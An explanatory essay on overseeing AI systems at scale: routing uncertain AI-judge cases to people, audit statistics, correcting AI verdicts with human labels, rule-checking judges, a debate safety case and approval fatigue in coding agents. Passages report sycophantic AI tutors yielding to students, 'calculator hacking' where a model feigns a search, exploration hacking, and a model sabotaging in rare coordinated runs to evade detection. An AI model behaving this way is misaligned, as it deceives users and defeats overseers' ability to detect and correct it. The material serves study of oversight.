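An AI evaluator might pass 15 percent of its cases to people, and it would have been right on 60 percent of those. Overall accuracy rises by 1.5 percentage points if people are right on 70 percent of the cases they receive, but falls by 0.75 points if they are right on only 55 percent. People can therefore help even if they are less accurate than the AI overall, as long as they are more accurate on the cases it passes to them. They may not be, because cases that are hard for an AI are often hard for people too.

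On disputed cases, as He and colleagues showed, an AI judge can appear to beat people merely because researchers score it against a pooled human label. It is fairer to score the AI and the people against reference labels that neither helped to make.

Experts disagree on some doubtful cases, and asking another expert won't settle those. Lail tried to separate a judge's ignorance, which expert labels can reduce, from real disagreement among people, which they can't. The test used 3,113 pairs of sentences, each labelled by 100 people. For the same number of new labels, choosing the cases with the most estimated ignorance removed 83 percent more error than choosing those with the most uncertainty from both sources combined. But a much simpler rule, choosing the cases with the fewest labels so far, did about as well.

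### A threshold with a guarantee

A supervisor who uses an AI evaluator's confidence to decide which cases to pass to people has to choose how much confidence is enough. With the method in *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024), the user sets a target, such as 90 percent agreement with people, and then calculates the confidence threshold that will meet it. The paper's AI judges were Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4-turbo, all now old, and their task was to pick the better of two outputs.

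The method first measures confidence with "simulated annotators". The researchers show a judge five examples of choices that one human rater made, then ask it about a new pair. They repeat this with examples from four other raters and average the probabilities that the judge gives to each option. Confidence is high if all five simulated raters favor the same option.

On a set of summaries, this reduced the average gap between GPT-4-turbo's confidence and its actual rate of agreement with people from about 20 percentage points to 4. When the researchers replaced the raters' choices in the examples with random ones, the gap still fell to 8 points, so most of the improvement came from varying the prompt rather than from imitating particular people.

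Next, the researchers use 500 cases with human labels to find the confidence threshold. They start by accepting only verdicts with near-total confidence, then lower the threshold in small steps. At each step, they count how many accepted verdicts differ from the human majority. Because a low count could be luck, they calculate the highest true disagreement rate that would still produce a count that low at least 10 percent of the time. They stop lowering the threshold before this upper bound exceeds the limit, which is 10 percent if the target is 90 percent agreement.

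In an invented example, 200 of the 500 verdicts clear the first threshold, and 12 of them differ from the human majority. That is 6 percent, with an upper bound of just under 9 percent, so the researchers can try a lower threshold. 250 verdicts clear the lower threshold, and 20 of them differ. The researchers keep the first threshold because the upper bound is now almost 11 percent, even though the observed rate of 8 percent looks good enough.

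In the final version, cheaper judges go first, each with its own confidence threshold. Mistral-7B evaluates every case. If its confidence is below its threshold, the case goes to GPT-3.5-turbo, and then to GPT-4-turbo if GPT-3.5-turbo's confidence is also too low. If GPT-4-turbo doesn't meet its threshold either, the system leaves the case undecided. A supervisor could send those cases to people.

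When the target was 90 percent agreement on summaries, the judges decided 55.7 percent of cases. When the researchers repeated the experiment with 1,000 random divisions of the data, the accepted verdicts met the target in 90.8 percent of the runs, about as often as the method guarantees. The two cheaper models made more than half of the decisions.

The allowance for luck was important. When the researchers left it out, using GPT-4-turbo alone and choosing the threshold that looked good enough on the 500 labelled cases, the model decided 57.7 percent of cases, but its verdicts met the target in fewer than half of the runs. On chatbot conversations with a target of 85 percent, the full method decided 63.2 percent of cases.

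The guarantee covers agreement with people, not correctness. If most raters prefer a fluent summary that contains a wrong figure, an AI judge's preference for the same summary counts as a success. The guarantee also applies only on average, so an evaluator could meet a target of 90 percent overall while matching people on 97 percent of the sports summaries it accepts and 75 percent of the medical ones.

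It also assumes that new cases resemble the 500 used to set the threshold. Jung and colleagues tested one exception by setting the threshold on answers from some chatbots and applying it to answers from others. The verdicts still met the target more than 90 percent of the time, with slightly lower coverage. A change of subject or a model that has learned to produce answers the judge rates highly could have a larger effect.

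People also disagreed more about the cases where the system abstained. On average, 82 percent of raters chose the majority's option in those cases, compared with 90 percent in the cases that the AI judges decided. A single rater's verdict is therefore less dependable in the undecided cases, and a supervisor may need several raters for each.

In a later paper, *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026), an uncertain AI judge first looks for evidence and abstains only if it is still uncertain.

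In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested escalation from one AI to another with current models. Jev, TypeSafe's decision model, judged each case first, and GPT-6 Astra took the cases where Jev assigned too low a probability to its own verdict. Jev costs less than half a percent as much per judgment as GPT-6 Astra. Of 1,610 pairs of answers set aside for testing, 31 percent went to GPT-6 Astra. The combination was 0.9 percentage points more accurate than GPT-6 Astra alone, at 41 percent of the cost.

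The share of cases that Jev could settle varied greatly with the task, so a supervisor can't assume that the share measured on one task will hold on another. GPT-6 had to judge 25 percent of the pairs in a general preference benchmark, 65 percent in a benchmark of difficult questions about correctness, and 74 percent in two new sets of questions. On the new sets, Jev and GPT-6 together were exactly as accurate as GPT-6 alone, and the saving shrank to a quarter.

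Li and colleagues found that about 100 labels from the new task were enough to set a threshold, if the researchers allowed for chance much as Jung and colleagues did. Choosing the threshold cautiously reduced the risk of losing more than two points of accuracy from about 45 percent to about 5. But confidence was a weaker guide when the researchers made the worse answer look more polished. In randomly chosen pairs of one wrong and one right verdict, Jev was less confident in the wrong one 84 percent of the time when the answers being compared matched in style, and 76 percent when style favoured the worse answer.

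### Fact-checkers and the sentences an AI was unsure about

The fullest test with people is a Google DeepMind fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues. It used 1,918 sentences from answers that Gemini gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. The AI rater, a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro trained to check facts, was right on 87.7 percent of the sentences, while the majority verdict of several online raters was right on 80.6 percent.

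The researchers ran the AI 50 times on each sentence. If more than 62 percent of the usable runs gave the same verdict, they accepted it, and otherwise they used the human majority's verdict. This sent 280 sentences to people, for a coverage of 85 percent. People were right on 71.3 percent of those sentences and the AI on 60.5 percent, so the formula above gives a gain of 0.146 × 10.8, or 1.6 points. Overall accuracy rose from 87.7 to 89.3 percent.

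People also found these sentences harder than the rest, but their accuracy fell by 9 points while the AI's fell by 27. Routing worked because of this difference and because the AI's confidence was well calibrated.

The gain was small partly because many of the AI's errors were in sentences that were not passed to people. The figures imply that the AI got about 236 sentences wrong, and about 111 of those were among the 280 that people received. The other 125 were among the sentences on which the AI was confident, so even perfect human verdicts on all 280 would have raised overall accuracy to only 93.5 percent.

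The researchers then asked whether the AI could help people with the sentences it was bad at. They divided raters into ten groups averaging 72 people. One group worked without the AI, and the others saw different parts of the AI's working. These are the average results for individual raters on the 280 sentences. The last figure in the bottom row can be calculated from the other two.

| What raters saw | All 280 sentences | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
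|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

Only the group that saw evidence without reasoning or verdicts did significantly better than the unaided raters. Raters who saw everything did best when the AI was right, but their over-reliance when it was wrong cancelled out most of that gain. Showing the overall verdict and a confidence score without reasons also led to over-reliance. Showing the verdict alone did not significantly increase over-reliance, though the result was close to significant.

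Accuracy changed little when raters saw only search results, or when they saw two opposing versions of the AI's reasoning, one for each verdict. With the opposing versions, accuracy was 64.9 percent. That display had twice as much text as any other, and raters may have ignored it.

Every group with an AI assistant read warnings that its output could be misleading, but these didn't prevent over-reliance. The researchers also offered some raters a bonus equal to their hourly pay for getting at least 80 percent right, but those who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts still made mistakes by following it.

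Evidence may have worked better because an AI can reach the wrong conclusion from a useful source. A rater who sees only the quotation can draw the right conclusion from it without first having to notice and reject the mistake in the AI's reasoning.

The evidence group was too small for majority votes, so the researchers repeated that condition with 264 people. The majority was right on 84.5 percent of the 280 sentences, which raised overall accuracy from 89.3 to 91.3 percent. But this round was open to people who had taken part before, and the researchers compared it with the unaided raters from the first round, so some of the improvement may have come from practice.

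A third round makes that more likely. Unaided raters from the same pool, who now had more experience, were individually right on 74.1 percent of the 280 sentences, about the same as the less practised raters who had seen evidence. This time, evidence gave no significant benefit. Showing everything, including the confidence score, reduced individual accuracy to 70.0 percent. Overall accuracy with routing was 90.3 percent when people were unaided, 90.5 percent when they saw evidence and 88.9 percent when they saw everything.

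The probable explanation is that the evidence gave new raters good sources, which they were bad at finding themselves. Once they had learned to search, the evidence helped them little, but a wrong verdict could still mislead them. Jain and colleagues didn't test this explanation directly. Whatever the cause, a supervisor should retest an assistant as the raters improve, because help that works in the first month may do harm later.

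Routing helped in every round, so its benefit is better established than that of assistance. The size of the benefit is less certain, because the researchers chose the 62 percent threshold using the same sentences on which they reported the results, and it might work less well on new ones. A range of thresholds below 74 percent also gave an improvement, which suggests that the result doesn't depend on the exact threshold.

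### Failures that both judges passed

When a supervisor sends people only the cases on which evaluators disagree, people don't see the failures on which evaluators agree. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk*, measured how much this misses. They tested whether AI tutors would stop correcting a student who pressed them to agree. In each conversation, a simulated student stated a misconception, the tutor replied, and the student pushed back. The student might cite class notes, ask not to be told they were wrong, or use advanced jargon that didn't apply. The tutor failed if it then endorsed or blurred the misconception.

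GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 acted as the tutors and also judged the responses. They disagreed on 530 of the 4,529. The researchers read all 530 and found 520 failures and 10 passes, so a response the models disagreed on was almost always a failure.

The researchers also read a random sample of 100 responses on which the judges had agreed. Two were unusable because of technical errors. Of the remaining 98, they changed ten (10.2 percent) from pass to failure. If that rate holds for all 3,999 agreed cases, the judges jointly missed about 400 failures, with a 95 percent range of roughly 220 to 710. The agreed cases could therefore contain almost as many failures as the disputed ones. The published failure rate of 14.1 percent includes only the ten missed failures that the audit found. Adding the estimated number of other missed failures would raise it to about 23 percent.

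GPT-5.2 and Claude were a poor pair of judges. GPT-5.2 passed all 322 of the GPT-5.2 tutor's failures that people confirmed, and 200 of the Claude tutor's 210. It probably did so mainly because its standard was lenient, rather than because it favoured its own model. In nearly all the disputes, only Claude marked a failure. GPT-5.2 was unlikely to catch failures that Claude missed, so their disagreements exposed a low share of errors.

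These figures are uncertain because the researchers did the labelling themselves, the line between tactful correction and giving in is often unclear, and ten reversals in 98 cases are too few to estimate the rate precisely. But the result fits other evidence. About 9 percent of the unanimous verdicts from Kohli's nine models were wrong. In *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026), three AI models classified students' difficulties in mathematics tutoring and agreed well with each other (alpha 0.77). Their majority verdict agreed only moderately with the human reference labels (kappa 0.57), no better than the best single model.

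Missed failures are the wrong responses that all the evaluators passed. The supervisor can count the passed responses but can't tell from the verdicts what share of them are wrong, so somebody has to audit cases where the evaluators agree as well as cases where they disagree.

The audit sample should be a random sample of the cases on which the evaluators agree. Reading the agreed cases with the lowest confidence may turn up more failures per hour, but it gives a misleading estimate of how many failures there are among all the agreed cases. A supervisor can do both if they keep the two samples separate.

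### One objection or all of them

When several evaluators examine a response, the supervisor can flag it for a person if any of them objects, or only if all of them do. The better rule depends on which mistakes the evaluators tend to make.

The first rule suits lenient evaluators. AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, from a centre at the National University of Singapore, describes AI judges that approved almost everything, including wrong outputs. Majority voting helped only slightly, because the judges that objected were usually outnumbered. It worked much better to treat an output as suspect when even a few judges objected. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), four AI judges assessed whether medical answers showed appropriate uncertainty. In a sample of 50, each judge passed between 10 and 16 answers that clinicians had rejected, and rejected only one to four that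 clinicians had passed.

MagicSchool, whose AI products millions of teachers use, had the opposite problem. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company's evaluators raised 140,000 flags in six months and that a second AI judge failed to confirm 94 percent of them. After a supplier upgraded one judge model, the pass rate for factual accuracy fell from 97 to 11 percent in a day. Staff had to investigate before they could tell that the products hadn't changed.

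The company has 21 evaluators, each checking for one kind of failure, such as a mathematical error or a mishandled sign of distress. For most of them, it now runs the same judge model three to five times and flags a response only if every run finds a failure. The system stops as soon as one run passes the response, so sound responses take little more computation than a single run. Staff also chose a judge model for each evaluator and rewrote most of the instructions to reserve "fail" for clear and serious problems.

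On 2,482 synthetic test cases, the old system raised 4,002 flags, of which 24 were real failures, while the new one raised 88, of which 43 were real. Precision, the share of flags that are correct, rose from 0.6 to 48.9 percent. The new system also found more real failures because staff had made some evaluators stricter about the most important problems.

Unanimity explains only part of the improvement. On three evaluators, the company changed only the number of runs, and flags fell by about 40 percent. Five of the 21 evaluators still use a single run. Rohlfs and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to the new instructions. They also tuned the system on the same 2,482 cases, and they checked the old flags with a partly automatic method but read all the new ones by hand, so the two precision figures aren't strictly comparable.

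Running one model repeatedly also can't remove a mistake that it makes every time. The evaluator for incomplete answers raised a flag only when all five runs agreed, yet all 20 of its flags on the test cases were false.

The report covers missed failures in less detail. The new system caught all 570 severe failures that staff had written or selected to be unmistakable, but nobody measured how many ordinary or borderline failures it missed. The unanimity rule makes such misses more likely, since one lenient run is enough to pass a response. MagicSchool keeps the split cases in a lower-priority record. Rohlfs and colleagues consider this acceptable because the evaluators help staff improve products after the fact, while separate systems alert teachers to urgent problems. They warn against using the rule for front-line moderation.

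An invented example shows what each rule costs. Two evaluators check 10,000 responses, of which 100 are failures. Each evaluator catches 80 of the failures and wrongly objects to 5 percent of the sound responses. Their errors overlap somewhat:

| | Failures | Sound responses |
|---|---|---|
| Both object | 70 | 95 |
| One objects | 20 | 800 |
| Neither objects | 10 | 9,005 |

If people read every flagged response and always recognise a failure, the two rules compare as follows:

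| Rule | Responses to read | Failures found | Failures missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag if either objects | 985 | 90 | 10 |
| Flag only if both object | 165 | 70 | 30 |

At five minutes per response, human review takes about 82 hours under the first rule and about 14 under the second. The extra 68 hours find 20 more failures, or about three and a half hours per failure. That is probably too much time if the failures are clumsy sentences in lesson plans, but easily worth it if they are replies that ignore a child's mention of self-harm. A company with both kinds of evaluator can use a different rule for each. It can also flag only unanimous objections and have people read a random tenth of the split cases. This would add 82 responses and let the company estimate how many failures the stricter rule misses.

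Both rules miss the ten failures that neither evaluator objected to. They are among the 9,015 responses that both evaluators passed, and a random audit of 100 of those responses would have only about a one in ten chance of including any of them.

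## Oversight without human review of every response

For a popular product, even the disputed cases are far too many for people to read. If a chatbot answers a million questions a day and its evaluators disagree on 1 percent of the answers, people have 10,000 cases a day to settle, which would take more than 800 hours at five minutes each.

There are four main arguments that people can supervise such a system without reading most of its output. A random sample shows how often the system fails. A few human labels can correct many AI verdicts. People can write the rules and let AI evaluators apply them. Training can reward honesty in a way that also produces honest answers that nobody checks.

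### What a clean audit shows

The argument for sampling is that people need to know only the failure rate, and that a random audit puts a limit on it. Suppose an expert reads 1,000 summaries, chosen at random from those the health website's evaluators passed, and finds no failures. If the true failure rate were q, the chance of drawing 1,000 sound summaries would be (1 − q)^1000. That chance is 5 percent when q is about 0.3 percent, so statisticians call 0.3 percent the 95 percent upper bound. After n checks without a failure,

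95% upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation is the "rule of three", which *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (2026) uses to plan audit sizes. A bound of 0.3 percent still allows 3,000 failures in a million summaries. The true number could be much lower, but the expert would need a larger sample to show it.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean checks needed | Time at five minutes each | Chance of at least one failure in 1,000 checks at this rate |
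|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 25 hours | Over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 250 hours | 63% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 2,500 hours | 10% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 25,000 hours | 1% |

If one summary in 10,000 is wrong, an expert who reads 1,000 will find nothing about 90 percent of the time.

These figures assume that the expert recognises every failure. If the expert catches only half, 1,000 checks that find no failures put a bound of 0.3 percent on the failures the expert would catch, and 0.6 percent on all failures. When Saunders and colleagues planted hard-to-spot flaws, unaided raters found 27 percent of them. At that detection rate, the bound on all failures would be about 1.1 percent.

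The checks also have to be independent. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) applies the same formula to false alarms from software that detects AI-written text, and warns that documents with the same author or related prompts can invalidate it. If the 1,000 summaries describe only 50 medical trials, and an evaluator that misreads a trial does so every time, the expert has in effect checked only 50 cases, and the bound rises to nearly 6 percent. The expert must also fix the size of the audit in advance, because stopping when the results look good requires a different calculation.

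Finally, the bound applies only to the summaries the expert sampled from. If the website changes its model or starts covering a new subject, it needs a new audit.

### Failures too rare to count by hand

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI used AI graders to forecast how often a new model would misbehave. They took real ChatGPT conversations, cut each off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. GPT-5 Thinking graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After the model's release, the same graders measured the actual rates. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases.

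The forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates measured later. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations and later measured 35.2. They attribute most of the error to differences between the simulation and the real product.

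The same graders produced both the forecasts and the later measurements. If they failed to recognise some kind of misbehaviour, it would be missing from both, and the forecast would still look accurate. Even a very large sample can miss the rarest failures. Williams and colleagues note that a catastrophe that happens once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of 1 million.

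Researchers can sometimes estimate the rate of a rare failure by first making it common. In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) further trained Qwen3-8B, a small model, to write code that compares secret tokens safely. The model fails if it writes an ordinary comparison, because the time that comparison takes can leak information about the secret. In 2,000 attempts, typically neither the original model nor the retrained one fails, so direct testing can't show whether the training helped without a few hundred thousand attempts.

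The researchers instead reversed the change that training had made to the model's word probabilities, and kept going in that direction until failures were frequent. They call the position along this path α. The retrained model is at −1, the original is at 0, and higher values give exaggerated versions of the original. At α = 4.5, 124 of 1,024 attempts failed. From the probabilities of those failed outputs, the researchers could also calculate s, the rate at which the logarithm of the failure rate changes with α. The retrained model is 5.5 steps away, so

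estimated failure rate = (124 / 1,024) × e^(−5.5s)

With a hypothetical slope of 1.5, the estimate would be about 3 failures in 100,000. In 37 of 41 tests, the method's estimate was within a factor of three of the directly measured rate.

This requires the full output probabilities of both models and a definition of failure precise enough to label each attempt. It can show how often a known failure happens, but it won't find one nobody has thought of. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) extrapolate from the test queries most likely to trigger a particular bad behaviour to forecast its risk across up to a thousand times as many queries as the test used. They also choose the behaviours in advance.

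### Correcting AI verdicts with a few human labels

If an AI evaluator is too lenient, the editor can still use it to measure average quality by working out how lenient it is. This requires correct human labels for a random sample of the summaries.

Suppose the evaluator grades 10,000 summaries and accepts 92 percent. An expert and the evaluator both grade another 400, chosen at random. The evaluator accepts 93 percent of these and the expert accepts 88 percent. The evaluator is therefore about 5 points too lenient, and the editor can estimate that 87 percent of the summaries are sound. The name for this method is prediction-powered inference:

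estimate = average AI verdict on the large set + average of (human verdict − AI verdict) on the small set

The large set makes the first average precise, so most of the uncertainty comes from the second, the average difference. If the expert and the evaluator nearly always agree, most of the differences are zero, and a few hundred labels are enough to estimate their average well. If they often disagree, the corrected estimate can be less precise than one based on the expert's labels alone. A refined version of the method gives the AI verdicts less weight in that case, and with the best weighting they never make the estimate less precise.

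Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, worked out how far AI verdicts can reduce the number of human labels needed. Let ρ be the correlation between the AI's verdicts and the correct ones. Even with unlimited AI verdicts, an unbiased method needs at least 1 − ρ² times as many human labels as it would without AI. To cut the labels by 90 percent, ρ would have to be about 0.95.

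They then prove that ρ² is at most one half if the judge's verdicts are right at least half the time but no more often than the model's answers. Such a judge can reduce the number of human labels needed by at most half. This limit matters most for a new model that is better than any available judge.

For example, suppose a model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly, and a judge's verdicts are also right on 900 of the 1,000. The saving depends on which mistakes the judge makes:

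| The judge's 100 mistakes | ρ² | Human labels needed instead of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Rejects 100 correct answers | 0.44 | 556 |
| Rejects 50 correct answers, accepts 50 wrong ones | 0.20 | 802 |
| Accepts all 100 wrong answers | 0 | 1,000 |

All three judges agree with the correct verdict 90 percent of the time, but the last one accepts everything and saves no labels. A high agreement rate therefore doesn't show that a judge will save much human work.

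Dorner and colleagues tested judges such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With yes-or-no verdicts, the judges could at best reduce the number of labels needed by less than half, except when a leading model graded the much weaker Llama-2-7B. Those models are old, but the proof applies to any judge that meets its conditions. The limit is higher when judging is easier than doing the task. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model it grades could reduce the number of labels needed by up to three quarters.

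This correction applies only to the average. The editor learns that the evaluator accepts about 5 too many summaries in every 100, but not which ones. The method is also of little use for rare dangers. If one summary in 10,000 recommends a lethal dose, there is a 96 percent chance that the expert's 400 summaries will include none that do.

### Rules that people write and AI applies

People could also write down what they want and have AI evaluators check for it. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, people write a list of principles, an AI model uses them to criticise and compare responses, and its verdicts help train the model that users talk to. People then need to read few responses if the principles express what they meant and the AI evaluator applies each one as they would.

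Rules can be vague, like the editor's instruction that a summary must be "accurate", and people may not notice until they look at actual cases. An AI evaluator may also apply the same rule differently when it appears with other rules. In *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) gave six AI judges 500 conversations and 57 rules simplified from OpenAI's published specification for its models. The judges checked each rule in a separate request, then the whole list in one request. A response that breaks any rule also fails the whole list, so the two procedures should give the same result.

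The results conflicted in roughly 10 to 30 percent of conversations with two rules, depending on the judge, and in 40 to 80 percent with all 57. The judges were nearly always more lenient when they saw the whole list. In one conversation, a parent asked whether melatonin was safe for a 10-year-old, and the AI said that it generally was and suggested trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 found that this broke the rule against giving regulated advice when it checked that rule alone, but not when it checked all 57. In another example from Liao and colleagues, a chatbot told someone who felt "a bit buzzed" to take over from a drunker driver. GPT-OSS-120B found a violation of the rule against encouraging illegal behaviour when it checked that rule alone, but not when it had the full list.

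The effect extended beyond rules about style. All six judges were also less likely to report a violation of a rule against pursuing goals the model wasn't given.

The study had no reference labels, so it can't show which verdicts were right. Checking rules separately can also produce too many objections. If a judge wrongly objects to 2 percent of sound responses under each rule, and these mistakes are independent, it will object at least once to about 68 percent of sound responses over 57 checks. Some of the leniency may therefore correct false alarms. But the melatonin and driving examples suggest that a long list can also cause a judge to miss real violations.

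Liao and colleagues tried three ways to reduce the inconsistency:

- Requiring a verdict on every rule before the overall verdict helped three judges but made Muse Glimmer and Claude Haiku 5.5 less consistent.
- Training Gemma-4-31B to match its own separate verdicts cut the inconsistency rate from 71 to 38 percent on new conversations. It changed 36 percent of the verdicts on the full list but only about 4 percent of those on individual rules.
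- Rewriting the rules with an AI model also helped. The two best versions made 18 and 21 percent of conversations consistent, and made 4 percent inconsistent. Both versions stated which rules take priority and where exceptions apply.

A more consistent judge isn't necessarily more accurate, so people still have to check some of its verdicts. Checking a rule in its own request is safer when a model must never break that rule, but checking all 57 rules this way takes 57 requests per response. Constitutional AI and similar methods typically grade by individual rule. Liao and colleagues didn't test how either way of grading affects a model trained on the verdicts.

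### Honesty when people judge few debates

According to the argument from incentives, training rewards can teach a model to be honest even if people judge few of its answers. Irving and colleagues argued that honesty is the best way to win a debate. If they are right, training on debates should produce a model that also answers honestly when no person is watching.

In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) set out what would have to be true for this to work. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. This one, from UK AISI, is called a sketch because important evidence is still missing.

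In one scenario, an AI company uses a model to do AI research. The model works in an offline data centre for perhaps 12 hours on a task that would take a person one or two weeks, then sends back a paper. The company then resets the data centre. A second copy of the model advises developers but can't run code.

Copies of the model debate during training, and another AI model simulates the human judges who decide the winner. People provide the judgments that the simulator has to reproduce, but they don't have to watch each debate. The company continues to train the model on debates about its answers and actions while it is in use. UK AISI argues that the system is safe if four claims hold:

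1. Training has brought the debaters close to their best strategies.
2. Debaters that use those strategies give wrong answers in at most a small share of cases, ε.
3. The error rate stays at or below ε while the model is in use.
4. A model with that error rate can't cause unacceptable harm in this setting.

Researchers don't yet know how to establish the first claim. A model might engage in exploration hacking, which means avoiding a strategy that would earn a high reward so that training never reinforces it. For example, a debater might never use a strong counterargument because it would reveal something to people. A commenter on the forum version of the sketch argued that ruling this out completely would be almost as hard as solving alignment. A model that reliably revealed everything people could verify would already be doing much of what alignment researchers want.

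The limit on wrong answers holds only if the form of debate isn't vulnerable to obfuscated arguments and human judgments don't have large systematic errors. Random mistakes should average out during training, but if people consistently fall for a certain kind of argument, training will reward it. Some truths may also be hard to defend in a debate, because people know them from long experience and can't break them down into steps.

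Continued training is meant to keep the error rate low as the model's tasks change. But it corrects a mistake only after the model has made it, so UK AISI restricts the argument to low-stakes settings, where a few bad decisions can do little damage.

Suppose the agent takes 2,000 actions in a run, at most 1 in 1,000 is bad on average, and sabotaging a paper undetected takes at least ten bad actions. The average run then contains at most two bad actions. If bad actions were independent, about one run in 20,000 would contain ten or more. But a model trying to cause harm could behave well in 999 runs, take only bad actions in the next, and still average 1 in 1,000. UK AISI therefore requires that runs can't coordinate, which is one reason for resetting the data centre.

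UK AISI doesn't think current techniques can support a strong safety argument of this kind. Another commenter doubted that the setup would work, because the debaters and the simulated judge might together persuade people to let them out. One author agreed that the low-stakes claim was the weakest part of the sketch, but still expected a period in which other safeguards could contain such systems and debate would help catch subtle sabotage.

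### Could a prediction replace a committee?

UK AISI's simulated judge predicts what people would decide. If an AI model could predict people's decisions accurately enough, people might not need to make them. A commenter, Charlie, raised this possibility under a forum post by Bridgers, Jain and colleagues about their oversight research at Google DeepMind.

The researchers had argued that some human input will always be necessary because people are the source of information about human values. In their view, an action can't be in line with human values if no person would endorse it, even under the best conditions for judging it. Charlie replied that a committee reviewing an AI's proposal is a physical system, so a sufficiently capable AI could predict its verdict. If the prediction is accurate, "actual humans meeting in committee is unnecessary". He added that a real committee is easier to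 manipulate than a predicted one. He also thought that people are too inconsistent for their verdicts to be the final standard, and that an AI should learn a notion of human values that is robust to this inconsistency and to disagreement between people.

Replying for the researchers, Bridgers asked how anyone would know that the predictions were accurate. People would have to test them. If the predictions passed, people could do less but would still need to check from time to time, because values change, the system might drift, and an AI might behave differently in use than in testing.

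Charlie is right that an accurate prediction gives the same verdict as the committee. But a supervisor needs to know that the prediction is accurate, and comparing predictions with real committees' verdicts is another form of sampling. A thousand matches in a row would still be consistent with a mismatch rate of about 3 in 1,000 for proposals of the same kind, and would be much weaker evidence about proposals unlike any that a committee has seen. An AI that looks for proposals the predictor will approve may also find ones it approves by mistake, as happens with reward models, which also predict human approval. A supervisor could reduce both risks by convening a real committee for a random sample of proposals and for any unfamiliar kind.

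Another reason to ask people is that they may have the right to decide, however accurately their answer can be predicted. A surgeon who is certain that a patient will agree to an operation still has to ask. Similarly, if a committee's role is to authorise an action as well as to assess it, predicting its verdict doesn't authorise the action.

### When someone must check before the action

Each of the four arguments is strongest when applied to average quality. A low error rate is enough when each error does little harm and someone can correct it, but a system with excellent average quality can still be too dangerous to leave unsupervised.

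Suppose an AI agent pays 100,000 invoices a year, and an expert finds no errors in a random audit of 1,000 payments. That result is compatible with up to about 300 bad payments a year. This may be acceptable if a typical error costs $50 and the company can usually recover the money, but the audit is far from enough if a single bad payment could bankrupt the company.

Review before action remains necessary when a single error, such as deleting the only copy of a hospital's records or releasing a dangerous dose of a drug, could cause severe and irreversible harm. Later audits and retraining may prevent the next error, but they come too late to prevent the first. For high-stakes settings, UK AISI suggests applying methods like its continued training to candidate actions before the system carries any of them out, but it hasn't yet developed this into a safety case.

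Instead, a supervisor can often limit the harm a mistake could cause. The company could cap the size of payments, delay them for a day or require a second account holder for large transfers. The hospital could keep backups that the agent can't reach. Random audits may then be enough, and people can concentrate on the few actions that remain irreversible.

### Approving every action

Asking users to approve every action protects them only if they pay attention. By default, Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, used to ask users before it ran commands or changed files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the result "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

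In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reported that users approve 97 percent of these requests. Most of the commands are probably safe, so that figure alone doesn't show carelessness. Anthropic's test with dangerous commands is more informative. According to the developer website Hyrax, people blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6 percent, while an AI classifier blocked 937, or 89 percent. The rate for people fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate didn't fall.

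Anthropic was testing its own product, and people may be less careful in a test than when their own files are at risk. The classifier also let 116 dangerous commands through. But a tired human would add little protection, since someone who caught 13.6 percent of those commands would stop only about 16 of them.

People seem to pay more attention when they get fewer approval requests and each one gives them more to consider. Hyrax reports that users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude Code proposes, compared with about 3 percent of individual requests. Users may often reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so the 39 percent doesn't measure how many dangers they catch, but it suggests that they read the plans. A supervisor could therefore let an automatic check handle routine commands and ask people to approve plans and irreversible actions. The supervisor can test whether people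 are still paying attention by occasionally including a harmless request that they should refuse and counting how often they approve it.
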